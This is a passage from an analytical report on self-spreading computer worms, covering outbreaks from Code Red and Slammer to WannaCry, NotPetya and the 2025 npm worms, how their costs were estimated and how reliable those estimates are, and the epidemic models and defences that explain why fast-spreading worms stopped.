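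The outbreak ended quickly because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered an unused web address that the program tried to contact. He did this on the first evening, and found that copies which received an answer stopped locking files. The NHS was also fortunate that the attack came on a Friday, since most general practices close at weekends. NHS England ended its emergency response a week later, and no NHS organisation is known to have paid the ransom.

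Defending against WannaCry would have been fairly easy. Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows without the patch or a version Microsoft no longer supported, and properly managed firewalls would have protected even those machines. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. In a statement reproduced in ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "relatively unsophisticated" and warned of worse threats.

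### NotPetya (2017)

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains how it spread from there without human help. It used EternalBlue to enter machines that lacked Microsoft's patch, then used a tool called Mimikatz to collect administrators' passwords from those machines' memory. With those passwords it could enter patched machines too, so one unpatched computer could expose an otherwise updated network. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

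Counts of the infected machines are patchy, but the Danish shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The company had 800 ships, 76 ports and 574 offices in 130 countries, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*. At its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, telephones and gates stopped working, and staff turned to paper documents. Maersk still handled about 80% of its normal volume by hand during the ten days it took to rebuild.

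Other companies took longer to recover. Six weeks after the attack, FedEx's European delivery business, TNT Express, was still using manual processes, and its customers were still waiting for deliveries and invoices. The American drug company Merck had to halt manufacturing, research and sales, and could not supply some vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nuance lost the service that transcribed doctors' dictation for hospitals. The failures at Merck and Nuance could have affected patients, but Crosignani and colleagues studied only the financial effects.

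Merck put its costs at $670 million, FedEx at $400 million and Maersk at $300 million. Five other listed companies bring the total to about $1.8 billion. Firms that bought from these eight lost much more, an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, because their suppliers could not deliver. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. They used up cash reserves and borrowed from banks, which let them maintain investment and employment, and afterwards they were more likely to drop the supplier that had failed to deliver.

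Estimates like these depend heavily on method. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* reported a figure from the same research that was twice as high, though the 2023 journal version by Crosignani and colleagues still found that losses to customers multiplied the original loss fourfold. Their study, the best-known measurement of the attack's damage, leaves out firms in Ukraine, the country the attackers meant to cripple. It also leaves out firms in Russia, government agencies, hospitals and any company without publicly traded shares.

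NotPetya had no central off switch like the one that stopped WannaCry. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because its makers had not designed it to keep track of the codes for unlocking files. Victims had to rebuild their networks from whatever had survived. Maersk could restore its systems from data that survived at its office in Ghana, which a power cut had luckily taken offline. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

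### Package worms and larger botnets (2025–2026)

The most prominent recent worm, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public library from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. When somebody installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for passwords and access keys and published what it found on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If it found a key to the programmer's npm account, it added itself to their packages and uploaded the infected versions. Anyone who installed one of those could then pass it on.

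CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 compromised packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed them and blocked new uploads that showed signs of the worm. A second version in November 2025 infected several hundred more packages and exposed stolen secrets in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories, which are folders where programmers keep projects. It was also more destructive, since it tried to delete the user's files if it could not steal or send out any keys. The clearest financial loss came in December, when thieves took about $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, a program for holding cryptocurrency. Trust Wallet blamed keys exposed in the November outbreak and promised to repay its users. In March 2026 another worm, CanisterWorm, used stolen keys to spread through npm in much the same way.

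Aisuru, the best-known botnet of 2025, was based on code that Mirai's author published in 2016. It infected routers, cameras and video recorders. Its operators once broke into a router manufacturer's update server, so that customers' devices downloaded the malware. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from floods of traffic, estimated that Aisuru controlled between 1 and 4 million devices. A related botnet, Kimwolf, took over about 2 million more, mostly cheap Android television boxes.

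In late 2025 Cloudflare recorded an attack from these botnets at 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the one that took down Krebs's site in 2016. It lasted 35 seconds, and automatic defences absorbed it. The attack on Dyn used far less traffic but kept millions of people from well-known websites, so an attack's size is a poor guide to the damage it does. Some of Aisuru's worst effects fell on internet providers in the United States, where heavy traffic from infected homes slowed other customers' connections. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted the servers controlling Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices, according to the US Justice Department.

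Worms also still use the methods of ILOVEYOU. In October 2025 a program spread through Brazil by sending itself to the WhatsApp contacts of anyone who opened it on a Windows computer. The same month, the security company Koi announced that a "self-propagating" worm called GlassWorm had got into add-ons for programmers' text editors and that people had installed it about 35,800 times. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the affected library, replied that GlassWorm did not spread by itself and that the number was inflated. Security companies supplied most of the figures for these recent outbreaks, often within days, so those figures deserve more caution than the measurements of Mirai.

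### Deaths and intentions

Nearly all the documented harm in these cases was lost time and money, and nobody has proved that any of the outbreaks killed anyone. But patients can be harmed when hospitals lose their computers. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts, King's College, later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The Synnovis attack didn't involve a worm, but the WannaCry worm also disrupted pathology departments, and at more hospitals. No deaths have been proved in WannaCry's case, probably in part because Hutchins stopped it quickly, and perhaps also because it is hard to link a death to a cancelled appointment.

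People who release worms often say the worms did more damage than they intended. They have an obvious motive for saying so, and the evidence supports them in only some cases.

The evidence suggests that Morris did not mean his worm to cause damage. He built in a check to limit copying, but got the numbers wrong, and then tried to distribute a cure. The appeals court accepted that the worm had copied itself far more than he expected. It still upheld his conviction, because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to cause a loss.

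De Guzman's account is less convincing. He told the BBC that he wanted other people's passwords because he could not afford internet access, and that he never expected the program to reach Europe or the United States. The server that collected the passwords crashed under the volume of incoming data, and WHYY's *‘ILOVEYOU’* presents this as a sign that its owner had not predicted such success. De Guzman may have been surprised by how far the program spread, but he had added the feature that mailed it to every contact and chosen a title that would tempt people anywhere in the world. He also did not need to overwrite people's photographs and music to get online.

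Whether Mirai's damage was intended varied from one attack to the next. The floods aimed at Krebs and Lonestar did what the attackers wanted, and Kaye confessed that a rival company had paid him to attack Lonestar. In the Dyn attack, some of the targeted addresses belonged to Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet also attacked Xbox and other gaming services that day. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that the attacker was after gaming companies and hit Dyn's other customers incidentally. The damage at Deutsche Telekom worked against the attacker, because a router that is offline cannot take part in an attack. That makes it easy to believe Kaye's statement in court that he had wanted to control the routers silently.

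Nothing comparable is known about WannaCry. The US government attributed it to North Korea, whose leaders have denied involvement, so there is no confession. The NHS was not a specific target, but ransomware makes money by depriving people of files they need, and a worm that attacks every vulnerable machine it can reach will eventually infect a hospital.

NotPetya is the hardest case to judge. Its whole purpose was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. Crosignani and colleagues describe it as spreading inadvertently beyond its original target, which is plausible for Maersk and Merck, since damaging them did nothing to weaken Ukraine. But even the damage abroad was foreseeable, because the attackers chose tax software that foreign companies in Ukraine also used, and made NotPetya able to spread through any network connected to it.

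## What have outbreaks cost in total, and can the figures be trusted?

The White House put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, and the US government called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Checking that ranking requires a list of other attacks and their costs. *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* presents what Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, describes as the first such database.

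### Johansmeyer's database

An event counts as a "cyber catastrophe" in the database if it cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars and hit a large number of victims. The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax cost $1.4 billion but does not qualify, because it hit a single company. Johansmeyer picked $800 million because a limit of $1 billion would have excluded two events. He found 21 qualifying events since 1998, with total losses of $310.4 billion. Losses in 2003 and 2004 made up $187.1 billion of that, mostly because of two email worms, SoBig ($65.2 billion) and MyDoom ($66.6 billion).

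NotPetya is far from the costliest attack on this list. Its $10 billion cost is $11.9 billion in 2023 dollars, about 20% below the average of $14.8 billion per event ($310.4 billion divided by 21). In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, Johansmeyer puts the gap at roughly 30%, which looks like a mistake. He had written elsewhere that 2017 as a whole was more than 30% above the *annual* average, and may have confused the two comparisons. A few enormous events also pull the average up, so an attack can fall below it and still cost more than most. In the latest version of the database, half the events cost less than about $5 billion, and NotPetya ranks tenth of 24.

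The totals have changed from version to version. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* (Johansmeyer) added four events from 2023 and 2024 to the earlier 21 and raised the total to $326.4 billion. It gives the combined cost of the four as $810 billion in one place, $8–10 billion in another and $5.7 billion in a third, and only the last figure fits the total. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events rather than 25, so one of the earlier events must have dropped out.

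The individual losses in the 2026 paper add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, but its summary by category adds up to $378 billion. The lower total is safer to use because it matches the average of $14.8 billion that Johansmeyer reports. Most of the rise since the first version comes from adjusting old losses for inflation at 3% a year, and he seems to have added one year too many for the older events.

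Six of the 24 events did not involve software that spread by itself. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, came from a security company's faulty update, and MOVEit was a mass theft of data through a file-transfer program. That leaves 18 self-spreading programs, or 17 without the Storm Worm, which despite its name relied mainly on spam that its operators sent. These programs account for more than 90% of the total cost. Mirai is not among the 24 events, and the Morris worm came too early to be included.

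### Compared with natural disasters

Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, according to the reinsurance company Swiss Re. That is nearly 14 times Johansmeyer's total for cyber catastrophes, as he notes in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024). He gives two different figures for natural disasters in 2024 alone, $320 billion in the 2026 paper and $635.8 billion in his slides from the same year, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* Even the lower figure is close to the total cost of all cyber catastrophes since 1998.

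He attributes the difference to how easily people can undo the damage. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut off 230,000 people for up to six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week because crews had to replace the over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers it had destroyed.

The two totals aren't fully comparable, since the cyber list leaves out every attack below $800 million and every attack on a single company. But the missing attacks would have to cost 13 times as much as the listed ones to close the gap. Johansmeyer also argues that his sources had more reason to exaggerate than to understate, which would make the true gap wider still. His conclusion that disasters have so far cost far more seems secure, though the cyber total itself is much less secure.

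### Where the numbers come from

Johansmeyer compiled these losses from 93 estimates he found online in 20 sources, many of them popular articles listing the worst viruses in history. Ten events have only one estimate, or several identical ones that were probably copied from one another. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He settled on $1 billion and conceded that it would be fair to call this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

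The simplest way to estimate an outbreak's cost is to multiply the number of infected machines by the hours each was out of use and by its user's hourly wage. If a worm disables a million office computers for five hours each, and their users earn $30 an hour, the estimate is $150 million. An analyst who assumes three million machines, ten hours and $50 an hour gets $1.5 billion. Neither set of assumptions is absurd. Real estimates also vary widely, and those for NotPetya run from $3 billion to $57 billion. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* gives $8 billion for WannaCry, twice the figure in Johansmeyer's database.

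Estimates that count every hour without a computer as an hour's wages lost can also be too high. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a report for the US Congress, note that employers would have paid their staff the same amount anyway, and that a business may make up its lost sales later. Estimates can be too low because companies conceal attacks to protect their reputations, and because a victim's accounts leave out its customers' losses. In the NotPetya attack, customers lost far more than the direct victims did.

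In the early 2000s, the press took most of its figures from two consultancies, Computer Economics in California and mi2g in Britain. Computer Economics gathered data from clients and other organisations, estimated the cost of clean-up, lost work and lost revenue, and scaled the result up to the whole world. Mi2g drew on contacts in banking and insurance and on hackers' bulletin boards, and its estimates for digital attacks included damage to reputations and share prices. Both firms sold security services, and outsiders could not examine their models. Their estimates for the same outbreaks, in billions of dollars at the time, sometimes agreed and sometimes did not:

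| Outbreak | Mi2g | Computer Economics | Figure chosen by Johansmeyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa (1999) | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | 8.75 | 8.75 | 15 |
| Code Red (2001) | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Klez (2001–02) | 14.89 | 0.75 | 18.9 |
| Slammer (2003) | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1 |
| SoBig (2003) | 30.91 | 1.10 | 37 |

The higher estimate for SoBig is 28 times the lower one. Cashell and colleagues suggest that one firm may have treated several attacks as a single episode, which would explain part of the gap. Computer Economics estimated that annual costs roughly quadrupled between 1997 and 2003, while mi2g, which counted a broader range of attacks, estimated that they rose a hundredfold.

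The cost of MyDoom, the other very expensive outbreak in the database, is just as uncertain. Johansmeyer uses $38 billion, close to an mi2g estimate of $38.5 billion. But a contributor to the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, gave mi2g's figure in June 2004 as $22.6 billion and called the firm "not necessarily well respected". Computer Economics thought no attack in 2004 had cost more than ILOVEYOU's $8.8 billion, according to InformationWeek's *Losses From Viruses Reach 5-Year High Swell* (2004).

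Johansmeyer usually sides with mi2g, and suggests that other experts' criticism of the firm may be the best indicator of its credibility. That is a poor argument, since bad estimates attract criticism too. About two-thirds of his total comes from six outbreaks whose figures appear to rest on mi2g's work or agree with it. Using Computer Economics' figures for Klez, ILOVEYOU and all viruses in 2003 and 2004 would cut the total from $356 billion to about $160 billion.

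The choice of source also affects the downward trend that Johansmeyer stresses most. In his figures, 82% of the losses came before 2005, and no event since 2009 has reached the average. He suggests that security has improved as the internet has matured. That may well be true, but mi2g's estimates dominate the early years, while the later ones come mainly from insurance modellers and the US government. Some of the decline may therefore be due to the change in sources.

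Recent events are easier to check. Two published estimates put the cost of the MOVEit theft between $9.9 billion and $15.8 billion by multiplying the number of exposed records by a standard cost of $165. Johansmeyer noticed that the same formula implied a $198 million loss for Wilton Re, a fairly small reinsurer. That was nearly 80% of its yearly income from life and health premiums, yet the company had announced no such loss. Insurers told him the worldwide loss was below $1 billion, so the published estimates were at least ten times too high. His paper contains no comparable check for SoBig or MyDoom.

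### What one survey answer can do

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why surveys are often even less reliable than the consultancies' secret models. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime last year, in a country of 200 million adults. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If one claims to have lost $50,000 and the other 999 lost nothing, the estimated national loss is $10 billion.

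A survey respondent who reports a loss may be telling the truth, misremembering or lying, and the researchers usually can't tell which. Surveying more people doesn't cancel out these errors, because nobody can report a loss below zero, but there is no limit to how much someone can exaggerate. The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the reported losses may be invented.

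A 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission reached about 4,900 people and produced an estimate of $15.6 billion. The commission had thrown out two answers as unreliable, and including them would have added $37.3 billion.

Florêncio and Herley were writing about phishing and identity theft, but a consultancy runs the same risk when it scales up a few clients' losses to the whole world. Florêncio and Herley did not conclude that cybercrime is trivial. In their slides on the paper, they answer that suggestion by saying that people who don't know the size of the losses should admit it.

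A more careful method is to estimate each kind of cost separately and state where data are missing. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) uses this method, separating the direct losses from crime, its indirect costs and the cost of defending against it. Britain's Ministry of Defence requested the study after sceptics complained that earlier ones had exaggerated the problem. According to Clayton (2020), a member of the team, tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, frauds that had moved online cost tens of dollars, purely computer-based crime cost about ten cents, and defences cost about $100.

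The team repeated the exercise in Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. Smartphones had overtaken PCs by then, but the team reported in Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) that the pattern was much the same. The paper's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), puts the cost of new computer crimes at tens of cents per citizen a year and the cost of defences at tens of dollars. Anderson and colleagues concluded that it would make economic sense to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on responding to crime, especially by prosecuting the people who run criminals' infrastructure.

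These figures are a useful corrective to totals in the hundreds of billions. But the gap between losses and spending does not by itself prove that people overspend, because losses might be much higher without the defences. An estimate of what crime costs in a typical year is also of little use for judging a very rare and very large attack.

### Why a quiet decade says little about the worst case

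Losses from outbreaks have a heavy tail, meaning a few rare events account for much of the total. In Johansmeyer's list of 24 events, SoBig and MyDoom account for 41% of the losses, and the 12 cheapest events account for about 7%. The exact percentages depend on doubtful estimates, but other data on computer crime are similarly lopsided. Florêncio and Herley cite complaints to an American reporting centre in which the average loss was $5,580 but the median was only $575.

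An invented example shows how a heavy tail can mislead people who rely on experience. Suppose one outbreak costing $1 billion happens every year. Each year also has a 1-in-10 chance of an outbreak costing $10 billion, a 1-in-100 chance of one costing $100 billion, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of one costing $1 trillion. Each of the four sizes adds $1 billion to the expected annual cost, so over the very long run outbreaks cost an average of $4 billion a year. Yet about 90% of decades would have no outbreak of the two largest sizes. In such a decade, people would typically see ten $1 billion outbreaks and perhaps one costing $10 billion. They would put the average at about $2 billion a year, half the true figure.

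Johansmeyer's list covers 27 years without a trillion-dollar event. If the chance of one were 10% a year, a run that long would happen only about 6% of the time, so 10% is probably too high. But the record does little to help distinguish a small chance from none, because at 1 in 1,000 a year, the same run would happen 97% of the time. Both calculations also assume that the odds stay constant, and Eling argues that attackers' tools and tactics change too fast for past losses to show how bad an extreme attack could be.

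This uncertainty does not mean that a catastrophe is coming. The example only assumes that a trillion-dollar outbreak is possible. Past losses are heavy-tailed, but that does not show how large a loss can get, and the maximum may be well below a trillion dollars if people can restore most machines within days. A period without a major outbreak also doesn't make one more likely.

Estimating the worst case requires a model, and the results depend heavily on its assumptions. Eling and two colleagues modelled six extreme attacks on the United States, including how disruption would spread from one industry to others. Their highest estimate was $62.1 billion, or 0.3% of US economic output, for an attack on hospitals. Their lowest estimate for the same attack was $6.2 billion, and much of the difference came from how quickly they assumed the hospitals would recover.

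The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published a far more alarming scenario, in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer finds this hard to believe, because a single event would have to cost more than ten times as much as all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years. But when losses have a heavy tail, the largest event can far exceed everything before it, so past totals can't show whether such a loss is plausible. That depends on how many machines one attack could reach and how long their owners would take to restore them.

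## Why did fast-spreading worms stop?

How many machines a worm can reach, and how quickly, roughly follows an equation that epidemiologists already used for infectious diseases. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. The equation works well for the first part of an outbreak but less well afterwards, largely because it omits most of the things that make worms stop.

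### The epidemic model

A worm that picks its targets at random starts slowly, because only a few copies are searching. Each new copy then searches too, so the number of infected machines keeps doubling at equal intervals. This exponential growth lasts only while most of the vulnerable machines are still clean. Later, more and more of the machines a copy finds already have the worm, and growth tails off. The logistic equation describes both phases:

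da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

- a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1.
- t is the time in hours.
- da/dt is the speed at which the infected share is growing.
- K is the number of vulnerable machines that one copy finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost all of them are clean.
- 1 − a is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean.

Solving the equation gives the infected share at any moment:

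a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Here e is the constant 2.718, and T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. The curve is shaped like a stretched S. Staniford and colleagues estimated K for Code Red at 1.8, so an early copy infected nearly two machines an hour. Once half the vulnerable machines were infected, the same copy would infect 0.9 an hour, and at 90% it would take more than five hours to infect one.

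K depends on how fast a copy searches and how common vulnerable machines are, as Moore, Shannon and colleagues explain in *Internet Quarantine*. If a copy probes 10 addresses a second, and 1 address in 10,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine, it will find one about every 1,000 seconds, so K is 3.6 an hour. If owners repair half the vulnerable machines beforehand, the worm has half as many to infect and also spreads half as fast.

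### Code Red (2001)

The flaw that the Code Red worm exploited became public on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch to fix it eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly probed machines that earlier ones had already tried.

A corrected version of the worm began spreading on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, counted them by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, which a worm searching at random would eventually probe. Many of the machines belonged to homes and small businesses. Infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which suggested that many of the machines were office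 computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

The worm stopped spreading at midnight, Greenwich time, because its author had programmed it to switch then to flooding the White House website. Researchers disagree about how many vulnerable servers were left to infect. Staniford and colleagues thought the worm had found most of them some hours earlier. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, estimated that it had found only about 60% five hours before midnight. Unlike the simple equation, their model accounts for people cleaning, patching or disconnecting machines during the day, and for the worm's own traffic slowing it down.

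Zou and colleagues got the 60% from a model whose settings they chose to match the data, not from a count. But the model also explains why Code Red's probes became less frequent in the last hours of the day. In the simple equation, the number of infected machines can never fall, so they warn that forecasts based on it will always overestimate a worm's spread.

Code Red returned on 1 August, when it was programmed to resume spreading. Machines with inaccurate clocks had kept it alive in the meantime. K was only about 0.7 this time, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that there were fewer than 40% as many vulnerable machines as in July. Yet Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, more than three-quarters of the July total. The count is probably a better guide to how many vulnerable machines remained, because congestion and blocked traffic can also lower K.

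### Slammer (2003)

Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. They give Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, although the growth rate that Staniford's team fitted (K = 1.8 per hour) would imply about 23 minutes.

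Slammer was faster because it did not wait for replies. A copy of Code Red had to connect to each address and wait for an answer, and it made about 11 probes a second. The whole Slammer program fit in a single 404-byte packet, which could infect the machine that received it. An infected computer sent these packets as fast as its internet connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak.

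Slammer's infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 1,024 after ten doublings and 65,536 after sixteen. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, which takes slightly more than 16 doublings, or about 140 seconds. The true total was probably higher, but twice as many machines would have needed only another 8.5 seconds.

Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines, mainly because congestion slowed its spread. The shortage of fresh targets explains little of the delay. The logistic equation accounts for that shortage and, with the same initial doubling time and 75,000 vulnerable machines, still predicts 90% infection in about 165 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, found that the outbreak followed this simple model for only about the first 40 seconds. By then local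 connections were filling up, and new copies had to compete with existing ones for the same capacity. Some networks failed altogether. After about three minutes the worm reached its maximum rate of 55 million probes a second across the internet.

The congestion also caused most of the damage. Slammer carried no destructive payload, but its traffic cut off many sites and crashed network equipment. According to CBS News' *Internet Worm Keeps Striking*, dispatchers at an emergency call centre near Seattle, which served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments, used pencil and paper for hours. GAO's *Information Security* (2004) repeats reports that the worm "shut down" a 911 centre, which seems too strong if dispatchers were still working by hand. GAO also mentions cancelled flights and a nuclear power plant where computers on the infected network could not communicate with each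 other.

Many Bank of America customers could not withdraw cash. The bank's whole network had 13,000 cash machines, including any that kept working. *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (ATM Marketplace, 2003) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that many, perhaps most, were working again by mid-afternoon. Across the internet, the congestion had almost cleared by Monday, two days after the outbreak. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analysed the worm, said in a statement published by the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

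### A forecast of faster worms

Five months before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues had warned that worms could spread through the vulnerable parts of the internet in minutes. They noted that a worm like Code Red spends most of its time infecting its first 10,000 or so machines. An attacker could shorten that stage by listing 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets in advance. Each copy of the worm would give half of its remaining list to the next machine it infected. Once the lists ran out, the copies would divide up the rest of the internet to avoid searching the same addresses twice. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, such a worm infected almost all of them in about 15 minutes.

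Staniford and colleagues also described a "flash worm", which would start with the address of nearly every possible target. The first copy would split the list into ten blocks and infect one machine in each, and that machine would infect the rest of its block in the same way. Each round would produce ten times as many new infections as the last, so seven rounds would be enough to infect 3 million servers. Staniford and colleagues estimated that this would take less than 30 seconds. They thought an attacker who controlled a million machines could play a significant part in a war between nations.

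Slammer confirmed that a worm could spread around the world before anyone could react, even without a list of targets. The time available to respond had shrunk quickly. Code Red caused widespread damage days after it was first sighted, according to *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, given by the director of CERT's coordination centre. Nimda, a worm released in September 2001, caused serious damage within an hour of the first report, and Slammer within minutes.

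No flash worm ever infected millions of servers in seconds. Slammer is known to have infected only a fortieth as many machines as the 3 million servers in the flash-worm scenario. Mirai took 20 hours to infect fewer devices than Slammer had infected in ten minutes. Attackers eventually controlled more than a million machines at once through botnets such as Aisuru, but they have mainly used them to flood targets with traffic.

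Staniford and colleagues described what an attacker could do and gave no probability that anyone would, so none of this proves their forecast wrong. But it does show that an attack can be technically possible for decades without anyone carrying it out on the scale its discoverers feared.

### What slowed and stopped the outbreaks

A worm can infect only machines with a flaw it is written to exploit. In June 2001 a survey found about 6 million web servers running the Microsoft software that Code Red attacked. The worm infected about 360,000 machines, partly because it worked only on Windows 2000. A worm's author can reach more machines by combining methods of infection. Nimda used at least five, including email attachments, shared folders and infected web pages. Speed also makes small groups of vulnerable machines more attractive to attackers. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm like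 Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, although that had previously seemed too few for a worm that searches at random to find.

Patches reduce the number of computers a worm can infect, provided that people install them in time. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited six months before the outbreak, yet Slammer reportedly infected some of Microsoft's own systems. In August 2003, Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reported that most US agencies had avoided serious disruption from a worm called Blaster, largely because they had already patched as many computers as they could. A week later, a variant called Welchia disrupted several agencies that had not finished patching.

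Once an outbreak has started, patching is usually too slow to stop it. After Code Red first appeared, Moore, Shannon and claffy tested a random sample of 10,000 of the infected machines every day. In late July the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would return on 1 August. The share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. By mid-August, owners had patched about 66% of the machines in Britain but only 13% of those in China.

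A patch can even help attackers. GAO describes how they compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that the patch repairs. Attacks can also come quickly, as in March 2004, when the Witty worm appeared only a day after the flaw it exploited became public.

Network operators can filter out a worm's traffic without repairing every machine. Slammer's was especially easy to filter because its packets were easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little important traffic. Many sites were blocking them within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, suggests that blocking the worm might have done more harm than the worm itself if it had used the channel that carries ordinary web pages.

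Code Red was a slower worm, but the filters that operators set up by hand protected only parts of the internet and did not halt it. The simulations in *Internet Quarantine* (Moore et al., 2003) suggest that even against a slower worm, a successful defence would have to respond automatically within minutes and cover nearly every route across the internet. Moore and colleagues doubted that anyone could build such a system with the technology and institutions of the time.

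Congestion slowed Slammer within its first few minutes, faster than any human defence did. It may also have slowed Code Red, whose probes went to so many unfamiliar addresses that some routers ran out of memory and restarted. But congestion is a poor defence because it also put cash machines and emergency terminals out of action. A worm that searches slowly may also avoid causing it.

Mistakes in a worm's code sometimes limit the harm it does, but not always. A single mistake crippled the first version of Code Red, but a corrected version appeared a week later. Slammer had faults in the code that chose addresses, so many copies could search only part of the internet. This hardly slowed the outbreak, because different copies searched different parts and together covered almost all of it. The Morris worm was more harmful because of an error in how it copied itself.

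Some worms stop because they are programmed to. Code Red was written to stop spreading on a set date, which ended the July outbreak. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw, shut itself down on 1 October 2001. WannaCry stopped locking files after Marcus Hutchins registered the web address it was checking. Defenders can't rely on finding such a switch, because a worm has one only if its author included it.

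Criminals who want to make money from infected machines have a reason to avoid spectacular outbreaks, because a stolen password or a captured router is worth more if its owner doesn't notice anything wrong. The incentive is clear, but its effect is harder to document than the other reasons fast-spreading worms stopped. Defenders could spot Slammer because it searched continuously for new machines to infect. Moore's team thought that if it had stopped searching after ten minutes, defenders would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

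Staniford and colleagues had already described a worm that would hide in normal traffic, passing from web servers to visitors' browsers and back, or between users of file-sharing programs. They thought it could infect more than 10 million machines. So attackers' preference for secrecy makes sudden disruption less likely, but it may not reduce the number of infections. Some attackers also have reasons not to stay hidden. The Russian officers behind NotPetya wanted disruption, and extortionists have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid.

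### Why infections linger

An outbreak starts to shrink when people clean infected machines faster than the worm infects new ones. Suppose every two infected machines infect one more, on average, before somebody cleans them. Then 1,000 infections lead to 500 more, those lead to 250, and the outbreak fades, even if thousands of vulnerable machines are still connected. It may never reach zero, because some owners don't know their machine is infected and others never clean it.

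New targets also keep appearing, for example when someone connects an old computer or reinstalls software from a disc made before the patch. Restarting a computer removed Code Red, which existed only in working memory, but did not repair the flaw. Many computers restarted during the July outbreak were probably infected again.

A worm can keep infecting many machines after its first wave. Code Red returned every month for the rest of 2001, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded attacks from 139,000 machines infected with it in the months after July. Blaster reportedly infected more than 120,000 computers in its first 36 hours, and by the following June Microsoft put the total at 8 million or more. The two figures come from different counts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the infections came after the first wave. Conficker, a worm released in 2008, was still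 infecting machines years after news coverage of it had faded.

A lingering infection may do little harm by itself and still be useful to another attacker. Code Red II left a back door on each machine it infected that let anyone take control of the machine. Nimda, released six weeks later, searched for those back doors and used them to spread.

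## Did public alarm about worms match the harm?

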